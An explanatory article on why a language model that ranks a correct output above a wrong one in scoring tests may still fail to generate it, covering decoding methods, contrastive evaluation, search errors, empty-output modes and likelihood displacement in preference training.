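# Scoring versus generating: why a model that prefers the correct output may not produce it

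## What is the difference between scoring an output and generating one?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the beginning of a passage. Current translation systems work the same way, but they also take in a sentence in another language and assign probabilities to its possible translations.

People can use a language model to score a text or to generate one. *Scoring* means giving the model a finished text and reading off the probability it assigns. *Generation* means having the model produce a text of its own. Researchers test models both ways, and the results do not always agree. A model can assign a correct sentence a higher probability than a wrong one and still produce something else when generating.

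### Tokens and the chain rule

Models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. At each position, the model takes all the preceding tokens, called the *prefix*, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the book's toy example, after the prefix "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The vocabulary also includes an end marker, so stopping has a probability too.

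The probability of a whole output follows from these by the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end marker. Products of many numbers below one soon become tiny, so in practice everyone adds logarithms instead. For an input x (a source sentence or a prompt) and an output y of T tokens:

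log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. The textbook's chapter *Machine Translation* works through an example with made-up numbers, in which a system scores "the green witch arrived" as a translation of the Spanish "llegó la bruja verde":

| Token | Prefix | Probability | Log-probability | Running total |
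|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (none) | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| green | the | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| witch | the green | 0.60 | −0.51 | −2.12 |
| arrived | the green witch | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.23 |
| end marker | the green witch arrived | 0.60 | −0.51 | −2.74 |

The score is −2.74, which corresponds to a probability of about 6.5 percent. Somebody supplied all the words in the first column, and the model only scored them.

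### Generating, and the choice of a decoder

When a model generates text, the program chooses the tokens instead of being given them. It computes the distribution over the first token, chooses one, adds it to the prefix, and repeats this with the longer prefix until it chooses the end marker. If it picks "all" in the example above, the next distribution puts 0.77 on "the". The rule for choosing is called the *decoding* procedure, or decoder, and the same model can write quite different texts under different decoders.

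The natural target in translation is the *mode*, the complete output with the highest probability. Finding it by listing every candidate is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of length twenty. Translation systems therefore use local search instead, as Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in their review, *Neural Machine Translation*.

The simplest local search is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Its first choice can rule out a more probable output. For example, a model with only two words, "yes" and "ok", might give "yes" probability 0.5 as the first word and "ok" 0.4. Greedy decoding takes "yes", after which the most probable continuation is another "yes", at 0.4, so "yes yes" has probability 0.20. But after "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, so greedy decoding misses "ok ok", which has probability 0.28.

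*Beam search* hedges against this by keeping the k best partial outputs at each step instead of one. (With k = 1 it is greedy decoding again.) Here is the witch sentence with k = 2:

1. The two best first words are "the" (−0.92) and "arrived" (−1.6). Both stay.
2. The program extends both by every token in the vocabulary and ranks all the results together. "The green" (−1.6) and "the witch" (−2.1) come out on top, ahead of "arrived the" (−2.3). Everything that starts with "arrived" is now gone for good.
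3. The best extensions are "the green witch" (−2.1) and "the witch arrived" (−2.5).
4. "The green witch" grows into "the green witch arrived" (−2.2). The other candidate takes the end marker, so "the witch arrived" is a finished translation with a total of −2.7. The program sets it aside and goes on with one candidate.
5. "The green witch arrived" takes the end marker as well, also at −2.7.

The two finished translations have almost the same log-probability, but the shorter one scores slightly higher, at −2.70 against −2.74, even though it omits the word "green". Raw probability generally favours short outputs, because each further token multiplies the output's probability by another number below one. The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Counting the end marker, "the witch arrived" then scores −2.70 / 4 = −0.68 and "the green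 witch arrived" scores −2.74 / 5 = −0.55, so the full translation wins. With normalisation, however, the decoder searches for the output with the best average log-probability per token, which may not be the most probable output.

Beam search, with k usually between 5 and 10, is the common decoder for translation. For chat and most other uses of large language models, sampling is more common. The program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" in the first example 44% of the time. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* explains that greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text that is the same every time. Plain sampling sometimes produces strange sentences, because the many very improbable tokens together have a sizeable share of the probability and the program occasionally draws one. Most systems therefore adjust the distribution before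 sampling, most commonly with *temperature*, a number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%, which is close to greedy decoding.

Under plain sampling, a system generates each output about as often as the probability it assigns to it. If it gives "the green witch arrived" a probability of 6.5 percent, it will write that sentence in about 6.5 percent of its attempts. Under greedy decoding or beam search, it may write the same sentence every time or never, depending on the alternatives.

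### Teacher forcing

Training a model is much closer to scoring an output than to generating one. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which one player guesses a hidden text from left to right. After each wrong guess, the other player gives the right answer, and the guesser continues from the correct text. In training, the model likewise computes a distribution for the next token, and the training program adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The true token then joins the prefix, whatever the model would have chosen, a practice called *teacher forcing*.

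The term also applies to testing. To score a *reference*, meaning an output (usually by a person) that the testers accept as correct, a program feeds the model the reference prefix at every position. Even if the model would have generated a wrong third word, the fourth word's score is unaffected, because the prefix contains the correct third word. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) points out that its own test has this asymmetry, since the model has the reference translation as context when scoring but has to predict that context itself when translating. The same asymmetry exists between training and use. *Exposure bias* is the name for the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and generating from the model's own, together with any harm it causes, though the amount of harm is disputed.

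Teacher forcing also makes scoring fast. In the table, the row for "arrived" needs the prefix "the green witch", which is available from the start, so the model need not finish the row for "witch" first. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can compute all five rows in one pass, with a mask that keeps each position from using the words after it. This is possible because, as Tan and colleagues explain, the number of operations that must happen one after another in a transformer layer stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas in older recurrent networks it grows with the length. Generation loses this advantage because the prefix for the fourth token does not exist until the program has chosen the third. An output of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes, and a beam of five has five candidates to extend each time. The lecture slides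 *Transformer PLMs & LLMs* draw the same contrast between a prompt, which enters the network in parallel, and the reply, which has to go back in token by token.

### Tests that rank

Because a model can score any text, testers can choose which texts it scores. In a *discrimination test* (many papers call it contrastive evaluation), they take a correct output, alter a copy so that it contains one specific error, and check which of the two gets the higher score. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give the example of "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets the item right if the first sentence scores higher, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. The words "The cats" add the same amount to both scores, so the result depends only on the verb and whatever follows it. Suppose the model gives "sleep" a probability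 of 0.02 after "The cats" and "sleeps" a probability of 0.001. The model then passes because "sleep" is 20 times as likely, unless the end marker reverses the result.

A translation item also has a source sentence. For "the timing is uncertain", the reference is "das Timing ist unsicher", and the *contrastive variant* is "das Timing ist sicher", which drops the prefix "un-" and reverses the meaning. Some tests use several variants. Müller and colleagues use the English sentence "It could get tangled in your hair", where "it" refers to a bat. The German word for bat is feminine, so the pronoun has to be "sie", and the model must score the version with "sie" above both the "er" and "es" versions.

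The length of the texts also matters. Vamvas and Sennrich give the plain sum of log-probabilities as the established score for language models and the per-token average as the usual one for translation. The choice makes little difference in the cat example, but it matters a good deal when the error is a missing clause, because the faulty version is then much shorter and a plain sum gives it an advantage.

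The test for grammatical agreement goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. (LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network.) They compared the probabilities of single words rather than sentences, checking whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A program collected about 1.35 million examples automatically by searching Wikipedia for present-tense verbs and noting whether each was singular or plural. The average error rate was misleading. Their language model chose the wrong verb form in only 6.78 percent of cases overall, because most sentences are easy, but it did worse than chance in the hardest cases, where several nouns between the subject and its verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys". Even a far larger model from Google was wrong 28.5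 percent of the time when a single such noun intervened.

Comparing one word works only if the words before it determine which form is right. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the error appears only at "ever", which is the same in both sentences, so there are no two forms to compare. For such cases, *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) compares whole sentences instead, using about 350,000 pairs built from templates. Marvin and Linzen meant the test to supplement *perplexity*, the standard measure of how well a model predicts unseen text on average. Perplexity doesn't always track grammatical accuracy. Of two models that other researchers had compared, the one with somewhat better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult agreement.

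Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, applied the method to translation. Simple rules turned some 22,000 English–German sentence pairs into about 97,000 items, each with one error of a known type, such as a verb in the wrong number or a lost negation. The scores were normalised for length, as they were when the same systems translated. Two of the systems had similar scores on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. The system that worked with pieces of words scored 26.7, and the one that worked with single characters scored 26.2. Their accuracy on the contrastive pairs differed more. When more than fifteen words separated subject and verb, the word-piece system got 90.7 percent right and the character system 82.3 percent. On names that were not in the training data, the character system did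 better, with 98.3 percent against 96.1.

Contrastive evaluation caught on because, once the rules are written, a new test takes almost no work to make, no one has to read or grade a translation, and the result concerns one phenomenon rather than quality in general. By 2021, Vamvas and Sennrich described it as one of the most widely used ways of testing generative models. BLiMP, an English collection used in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Researchers still build similar tests for other languages. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026), for example, uses sets of three noun forms.

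Sennrich warned that a model may rank a pair correctly and still make the tested error when it translates, or rank the pair wrongly and translate without error. Müller and colleagues described their test as one of distinguishing good translations from bad ones, not of translating. In the made-up cats example, "sleep" was twenty times as probable as "sleeps", but 97.9 percent of the probability went to other tokens, which the test did not compare.

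## How can a model score the correct output higher and still return another?

Suppose a model has to translate "It works" into German, and the previous sentence shows that "it" is a prototype. The German noun, "der Prototyp", is masculine, so the pronoun should be "er". The reference is "Er funktioniert", and the contrastive variant is "Es funktioniert", with the neuter pronoun. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model write only two-word sentences, with three possible first words and two possible verbs. The extra first word, "das", means "that", and German speakers often use it where English has "it". The extra verb, "läuft", literally means "runs" but can also mean "works". Here are some made-up probabilities:

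| First word | Its probability | "funktioniert" next | "läuft" next | Whole output with "funktioniert" | Whole output with "läuft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Er | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Das | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Es | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The reference scores 0.225 and the variant 0.21, so the model passes the test. "Er funktioniert" is even the mode, since none of the other five outputs is as probable. What the system returns nevertheless depends on the decoder:

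- Greedy decoding starts with "Das", and then the two verbs tie.
- Beam search with k = 2 keeps "Das" and "Es" after the first step and drops "Er". The best output it can still build is "Es funktioniert", the very error in the contrastive variant.
- Beam search with k = 3 keeps all three first words and returns the reference.
- Sampling starts with "Es" in 35 percent of attempts and with "Er" in 25 percent.

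So a model with one and the same test result uses the right pronoun always, never or a quarter of the time.

The low starting probability of "er" is realistic. In the news data on which Müller and colleagues trained their systems, "it" corresponded to "es" 33.4 percent of the time and to "er" only 5.8 percent. (The count includes sentences like "it is raining", where "it" refers to nothing.)

A model can score the reference above an incorrect alternative and still return another output for four reasons. The decoder may discard the reference, an output outside the pair may outscore both members, the pair may not represent all the sentences that contain the right word, or the model may never write the words that precede the tested one in the reference.

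### The decoder drops the reference

The translation beginning with "Er" has a lower score after the first word. It would catch up at the second, where "funktioniert" is almost certain, but a beam search of width two has already discarded it. Eikema and Aziz (2020) explain in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that beam search makes at most a crude estimate of what is still to come, so it can prune good translations too early.

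A *search error* is a failure to find the mode. In a *model error*, the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one, so no amount of searching helps. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found search errors in more than half of the sentences they translated with a standard system and a beam of ten.

The same pattern of an improbable start and a near-certain continuation occurs in real systems, though the best-documented case involves unwanted outputs. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) reports that 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the sentence pairs in two standard training sets had "translations" that were mostly copies of the source. The paper's English–French model learned to copy from these examples. It gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in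 the data, but after three tokens it continued the copy almost deterministically.

A narrow beam usually discards the copy at its first word. A wider beam is more likely to keep it, and the copy then ends up scoring higher than the real translations. The share of copies in the output rose from 2.6 percent with greedy decoding to 3.5 percent with a beam of 20. Pruning therefore does some good here, and a better search makes the translations worse. The same kind of pruning removes the prototype's pronoun.

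### An output outside the pair scores higher than both

Suppose one row of the table changes so that, after "Das", "funktioniert" has a probability of 0.7 and "läuft" 0.3. "Das funktioniert" then has a probability of 0.28, which makes it the mode, and beam search returns it at every width. The test result stays the same, because the pair still scores 0.225 against 0.21.

This is a model error if one rejects "Das funktioniert" as a translation here, though some German speakers would accept it. Either way, it is not a search error, and the model does not produce the tested word. Müller and colleagues warned that an entirely different translation might rank higher in the system's beam. Their test could not reveal a preference for "das" because it left out cases where "it" is translated as anything other than a personal pronoun. Tests on single words have the same gap, which *Targeted Syntactic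 Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* notes in its own accuracy measure.

A tester can rule out such a competitor if the reference is more probable than all the outputs outside the pair combined. In the original table, those outputs have a total probability of 0.565, so the pair's probabilities alone can't rule one out.

A similar condition applies to multiple-choice questions, where the usual concern is instead that ranking the listed answers understates how well the model would answer freely. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues point out that different strings can express the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is listed, the probability that the model gives to "PC" doesn't count, and a wrong answer may rank first.

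*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that unlisted synonyms cannot change which answer wins when their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two best answers on the list. Its example asks what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. The model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would only reach 0.45.

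When Wiegreffe and colleagues put the answer choices and two solved examples in the prompt, models trained to follow instructions met this condition on at least 95 percent of multiple-choice questions. The prototype pair is far from meeting it, with a gap of 0.015 and a probability of 0.565 outside the pair.

Vamvas and Sennrich provide direct evidence that, for whole sentences, the higher-scoring member of a test pair is usually far from the output the system would choose. They let their English–German systems translate each source sentence freely, then compared that translation's average log-probability per token with that of the higher-scoring member of the pair. In the four test sets of their main experiment, which used human references, the system's own translation scored higher by 1.2 to 1.3 per token for large models and by 2.5 to 2.8 for smaller models trained on the large models'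 translations.

These gaps are large. A lead of 1.3 makes each token about 3.7 times as probable on (geometric) average, so if both translations are twenty tokens long, the system's own is about 200 billion times as probable. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems instead, the lead shrank to 0.3 or 0.4 for the large models. The system's own translation may well be correct in different words, so a lead like this does not mean that it contains the tested error. But the tester has learned from the pair only which of two rather improbable sentences is less improbable.

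### The pair is only two of many sentences

In the original table, "Er funktioniert" has a higher probability than "Es funktioniert", but all the outputs with "Er" add up to 0.25 and all those with "Es" to 0.35. The order reverses because "Er läuft" has a probability of only 0.025 and "Es läuft" has 0.14. The choice of verb has nothing to do with the gender of a prototype, but if the reference writer had chosen "läuft", the model would have failed the test by a factor of more than five.

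*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this point with a toy example of subject–verb agreement, in which "The keys to the cabinet" can continue only with "is", "are", "exist" or "exists". The model gives "are" more probability than "is", but "exists" more than "exist". It therefore scores 100 percent on a test that uses only the verb "be", and 50 percent on one that counts both verbs equally. The correct forms, "are" and "exist", have a combined probability of 0.7, so a sampled verb is correct 70 percent of the time.

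They then measured all three quantities on real models, using between 980 and 1,265 verbs depending on the model. GPT-2, an English language model from 2019, scored 97 percent on the usual pair test for sentences in which a relative clause about the subject separates it from the verb. Weighted by the model's own probabilities, only 82 percent of the verb forms were correct. The first figure counts how often the correct form scored higher, while the second adds up the probability given to correct forms. The second is much closer to what a user would see, though it still covers only present-tense forms of verbs on the list.

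A model can also score the wrong output higher in a test and still be likely to produce a correct one. One test sentence begins "The senators that the skater", and the next verb must agree with "skater". The test used the verbs "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT, a model that fills in gaps in sentences, scored the wrong form of "like" higher. But the verbs it gave the highest probability were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", which are all correctly singular. BERT therefore failed on a verb it was unlikely to produce.

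The decoder also affects how often a model produces a correct output. On one construction, sampling from BERT's whole distribution would give a grammatical verb 91 percent of the time. Sampling only from the most probable words that together make up 60 percent of the total probability would raise that to 97 percent. The pair test gives the same score in both cases.

An alternative, used by the ctxPro test set, is to let the system translate and check whether the expected word appears anywhere in the result. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, converted ctxPro into a ranking test by replacing the expected word in each reference with another word from the same category. They used this version, along with the pronoun test of Müller and colleagues, on current language models of up to nine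 billion parameters. The conversion suits their purpose of finding the parts of a network that use context. But the converted test covers only the reference translation, whereas the original accepts any translation that contains the expected word.

### What the pair cancels out

So far the tested word has come first. Usually other words precede it, and like "The cats" in the earlier example, they drop out of the comparison. Write the reference as a prefix p, the right word a and a remainder s. The contrastive variant has the same p and s but the wrong word b. By the chain rule,

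log P(p a s | x) = log P(p | x) + log P(a | x, p) + log P(s | x, p, a)

log P(p b s | x) = log P(p | x) + log P(b | x, p) + log P(s | x, p, b)

Subtract the second line from the first, and log P(p | x) disappears:

difference = [log P(a | x, p) − log P(b | x, p)] + [log P(s | x, p, a) − log P(s | x, p, b)]

The model passes when this difference is positive, whether the probability of the prefix is one in ten or one in ten billion. The test therefore cannot show whether the model would ever write that prefix.

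The first bracket compares the probabilities of the two words at the point where they occur. The second compares the probability of the remaining text after each word. For the prototype, the first is log(0.25/0.35) = −0.34 and the second is log(0.9/0.6) = +0.41, for a total of +0.07. The model passes only because of the word after the pronoun. A decoder choosing the pronoun can use only the first bracket, unless it keeps both candidates until the next step.

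*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) studied whether English models use a person's stated pronouns, and found that scoring and generation gave conflicting results on 20.2 percent of items. The paper also shows that if the next word is certain to be one of the listed pronouns, the chance that a sampled pronoun differs from the scoring test's choice is one minus that choice's share of the probability. For the prototype, with only "er" and "es" listed, this chance is 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 58 percent. Even if the test had chosen the more probable pronoun, the two methods would still disagree 42 percent of the time, because sampling does not always take the most probable word.

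### The model writes a different prefix

To find how often the model uses the right word, one has to put the missing term back. Take the sentence "Now it works", again about the prototype, with the reference "Jetzt funktioniert er". In German the verb comes before the pronoun here, so the model chooses the verb first. It has three options, again with made-up numbers:

| Prefix | Probability that the model writes it | "er" next | "es" next |
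|---|---|---|---|
| Jetzt funktioniert | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Jetzt geht | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Jetzt läuft | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Jetzt geht es" is a stock phrase, which is why "es" is so probable in the second row. The test uses only the first row. If the sentence is equally likely to end after either pronoun, the model passes comfortably, with 0.50 against 0.30. The frequency of "er" in sampled translations is a sum over all the prefixes, each weighted by how often the model writes it:

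P(er | x) = Σ P(p | x) · P(er | x, p) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.255

The same sum for "es" gives 0.64, so the model uses the wrong pronoun two and a half times as often as the right one, although it scores the right one higher after the reference prefix. If the model instead wrote "Jetzt funktioniert" 90 percent of the time and each of the other prefixes 5 percent, "er" would rise to 47 percent and "es" would fall to 34 percent. The test result would stay the same, because only the prefix probabilities changed, and they cancel when the test compares the two outputs.

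The prefix can even change which word is correct. If the model has already translated "prototype" as "das Modell", then "es" is right and "er" is wrong. A test that supplies "der Prototyp" as context doesn't cover this case. Müller and colleagues left open how much worse systems perform when they use their own earlier output as context.

With three prefixes the sum is easy, but real models have far too many to add up. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) treat the general problem in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. The exact probability that a given word will be the tenth from now is a sum over every possible sequence of nine words before it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its sum would cover about 2 × 10⁴² sequences. They also consider whether one word will appear before another, which is close to what a pronoun test is meant to find out.

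Adding up the probabilities of the sequences that beam search finds gives only a lower bound on an event's probability, because it leaves out all other sequences. Counting how often the event occurs in many sampled outputs avoids this bias, but the count can be noisy, especially for rare events. Boyd and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling only words compatible with the event and then correcting for the restriction. When they estimated how soon GPT-2 would end a sentence, this cut the variance to about a sixth of that of plain sampling for the same amount of computation.

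### When the prefix does not quite cancel

The cancellation above is exact for plain sums of log-probabilities. It also holds for per-token averages if both sentences have the same number of tokens. If one of the two words takes an extra token, length normalisation divides the shared prefix's log-probability by two different numbers, so part of it stays in the comparison.

Suppose the reference has 10 tokens and the variant 11, and they share a prefix with a log-probability of −5. The rest of the reference adds −3 and the rest of the variant −4. The average log-probabilities per token are −8/10 = −0.80 and −9/11 = −0.82, so the reference scores higher. If only the prefix's log-probability changes, to −20, the averages become −23/10 = −2.30 and −24/11 = −2.18, and the variant scores higher.

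When scores are averaged per token, an improbable prefix helps the longer sentence, which spreads the penalty over more tokens. This effect has no bearing on whether the model would write the prefix. Testers cannot always avoid unequal lengths. Subramonian and colleagues normalise for length because tokenisers tend to break rare pronouns such as "xe" into several pieces, and summing the token log-probabilities would put those pronouns at a disadvantage.

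### A large lead and a tiny probability

A ranking also doesn't show how probable the top output is. Suppose a reference has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2. The model is confident, since this corresponds to a probability of about 82 percent per token. But the total log-probability is −10, which is a probability of about 0.000045, so sampling would produce the reference about once in 22,000 attempts. If the contrastive variant has a log-probability of −15, the reference is almost 150 times as probable. Even if the variant were so improbable that this ratio rose to a million, sampling would produce the reference no more often.

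A good translation model can give a reference a low probability because a sentence may have thousands of good translations. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each source sentence from their English–French model and found that together they covered only 24.9 percent of the probability on average. The model scored the human references much lower than its beam search outputs. Yet when professional translators compared the two, they preferred the system's translation in 46.4 percent of cases and the human one in 42.0 percent.

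Even the output that beam search returns can be rare. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems translating news between English and German. For more than half of the sentences, the beam search translation was not among the samples. For over 40 percent, all 1,000 samples differed from one another. On test material for Nepali and Sinhala, where the systems had far less training data, the beam search translation was missing for more than 90 percent of sentences. When distributions are this flat, the frequency of one exact string is a poor indicator of quality. The relevant quantity is the combined probability of all the outputs that are right in the respect being tested, which a pair test does not measure.

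Training can improve a model's ranking of two responses while making the preferred one less probable. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used training method, uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the model to widen the gap between their log-probabilities, relative to the gap before training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective directly keeps the probability of either response from falling. Suppose that the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the rejected one from 0.05 to 0.0001. The preferred response was twice as probable as the rejected one and is now 200 times as probable, so the model has improved a great deal by the measure used in training. But it now produces the preferred response a fifth as often as before, and about 13 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair.

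*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this decline in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It can be harmless if the probability goes to other good responses, but the probability can also go to responses that mean the opposite of the preferred one, which happened even in experiments with a single prompt and one-token responses. Once the decline starts, it tends to continue. In experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 percent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the training data kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified objective that pulls such responses back towards their original probability, the figure was 4.21 percent. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) instead adds a training term that directly rewards the model for the probability of the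 preferred response, and reports that the decline was largely absent.

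## How often does beam search miss the model's highest-scoring output?

Counting search errors requires knowing the model's highest-scoring output, called the mode. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne became the first to compute it for an unrestricted neural translation system, and they did so for a whole test set. Beam search with a beam of ten missed the mode in 57.7 percent of sentences. These misses were mostly beneficial, because the mode was usually an empty translation.

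### How exact search works

Each added token lowers an output's log-probability, so no continuation can score higher than its prefix. Once a program has found one complete translation, it can therefore discard every prefix that scores lower than that translation, along with all outputs that begin with that prefix.

Suppose beam search has returned a translation with a log-probability of −10. Exact search then goes like this:

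1. The score to beat is −10.
2. The program first tries ending the output immediately. If the end marker has a log-probability of −9.4 in the first position, the empty translation is the best so far, and the score to beat rises to −9.4.
3. The program follows one first word, then one second word after it, and so on, always trying the end marker before any other token.
4. When a prefix falls below −9.4, the program abandons it, backs up and tries the next word.
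5. When no prefixes are left to try, the best complete translation is the mode.

Exact search is too slow for everyday use. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) counted how many times the network had to run for each sentence. About half of their sentences needed no more than 1,000 runs, but some needed around 100,000. Beam search with a beam of five needs 150 runs for a thirty-token translation.

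### What the 2019 experiment found

The test set consisted of 2,169 English news sentences, and the system translated them into German with a transformer of the standard "base" size.

| Search | Mode missed | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of ten and still missed the mode in 53.6 percent of sentences.

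The beam of ten never returned an empty translation, so it missed the mode in all of the 51.8 percent of sentences where the mode was empty. It missed a non-empty mode in another 5.9 percent of sentences, or about one in eight of the sentences that had one. Beam search was thus fairly good at finding the mode when it wasn't empty.

The model's highest-scoring output was empty most often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. Among other kinds of network, a recurrent model scored the empty output highest for 47.7 percent of sentences and a convolutional one for 41.2 percent. The rate was lower, at 25.8 percent, for a larger, carefully tuned transformer.

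Stahlberg and Byrne also tried ruling out very short outputs by requiring at least a quarter of the source sentence's length. Many of the new highest-scoring outputs were still only 30 to 50 percent as long as the source, so the bias was towards short outputs in general. They then fixed the length exactly, on the 48.3 percent of the test set where this was feasible. At the length of beam search's output, exact search got the same BLEU score as beam search, 37.0. At the length of the reference, it got 37.9, so more search did no harm once the length was fixed.

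Length normalisation also helped. Exact search for the best average per token scored 36.4 on these sentences, compared with 27.2 for exact search on the plain sum. A beam of ten without normalisation still scored higher, at 37.0.

### Why a better search can return a worse translation

A plain sum of log-probabilities favors short outputs, and the empty translation most of all, since its only token is the end marker. In the German–English system studied in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020), the end marker had an average log-probability of −9.41 in the first position, or about one chance in 12,000. The reference translations averaged −0.51 per token. At that rate, a 20-token translation scores −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.41.

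A common explanation for this length bias is *local normalisation*, meaning that the next-token probabilities sum to one after every prefix. The continuations of a prefix can therefore only divide up the probability it already has. Stahlberg and Byrne cite Murray and Chiang's argument that the model must assign the right probability "budget" to all the longer translations at the first word, which is hard to learn. Murray and Chiang link this to *label bias*, a known defect of locally normalised models. Eikema and Aziz object that label bias arises when a model receives its input bit by bit, whereas a translation model has the whole source sentence from the start.

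Either way, there is a puzzle. The training data of Shi and colleagues contained no empty translations, so training should have made the end marker one of the least probable first tokens. Yet it was almost 4,000 times as probable there as the least probable word. They found two causes:

- *Label smoothing*, a common training technique, aims for a probability of, say, 90 percent for the correct token instead of 100 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. This makes long translations pay a little at every token. Without it, the twenty-token translation would have scored about −8.0 and the empty one −8.94, so the translation would have won. But turning smoothing off only reduced the share of empty outputs from 52.5 to 43 percent, with a beam of 512.
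- Every sentence ends with the same marker, whatever its length, so some of the probability the model learns for it at other positions leaks into the first. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own end marker, empty outputs fell from 52.5 to 2.5 percent. The outputs were still only about three quarters as long as the references.

Their test used just 200 sentences per language pair, but the effects are large.

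Noisy training data can produce other bad modes. Ott and colleagues, whose system learned to copy source sentences, tested this by replacing some of the translations in a clean training set with copies of the source. When they replaced 1 percent, the BLEU score with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points. At 10 percent, the score fell by more than half with every beam size they tried, but not with greedy decoding. On the clean data, wider beams improved the translations.

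Even a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise of this kind. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations, where some share of the training examples come from a set of 10 bad outputs. A good translation remains the mode as long as that share is below one third. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a bad output the mode, because each good abstract is far less probable than that. Sampling from the model would still produce the bad output only about once in a trillion attempts.

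This also explains an apparent contradiction in their measurements of a Chinese–English system. As source sentences got longer, the empty translation became less probable but was more often the mode, because the probability of each individual full translation fell even faster.

### The most probable output is not a typical one

Eikema and Aziz drew a more general conclusion, which they called the *inadequacy of the mode*. If the mode holds only a tiny part of the total probability, its defects are weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. In a hundred tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is about 0.00003. A typical sequence has around ten tails.

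The translation models behaved the same way. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Depending on the language pair, 2.8 to 33.3 percent of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. The samples matched the references in length reasonably well, while the beam search outputs were usually too short. A short mode therefore does not mean that the model underestimates how long translations should be.

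But the mode is sometimes the better choice. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. The probabilities are the same as in the coin example, but the typical sample has ten mistakes and the mode has none.

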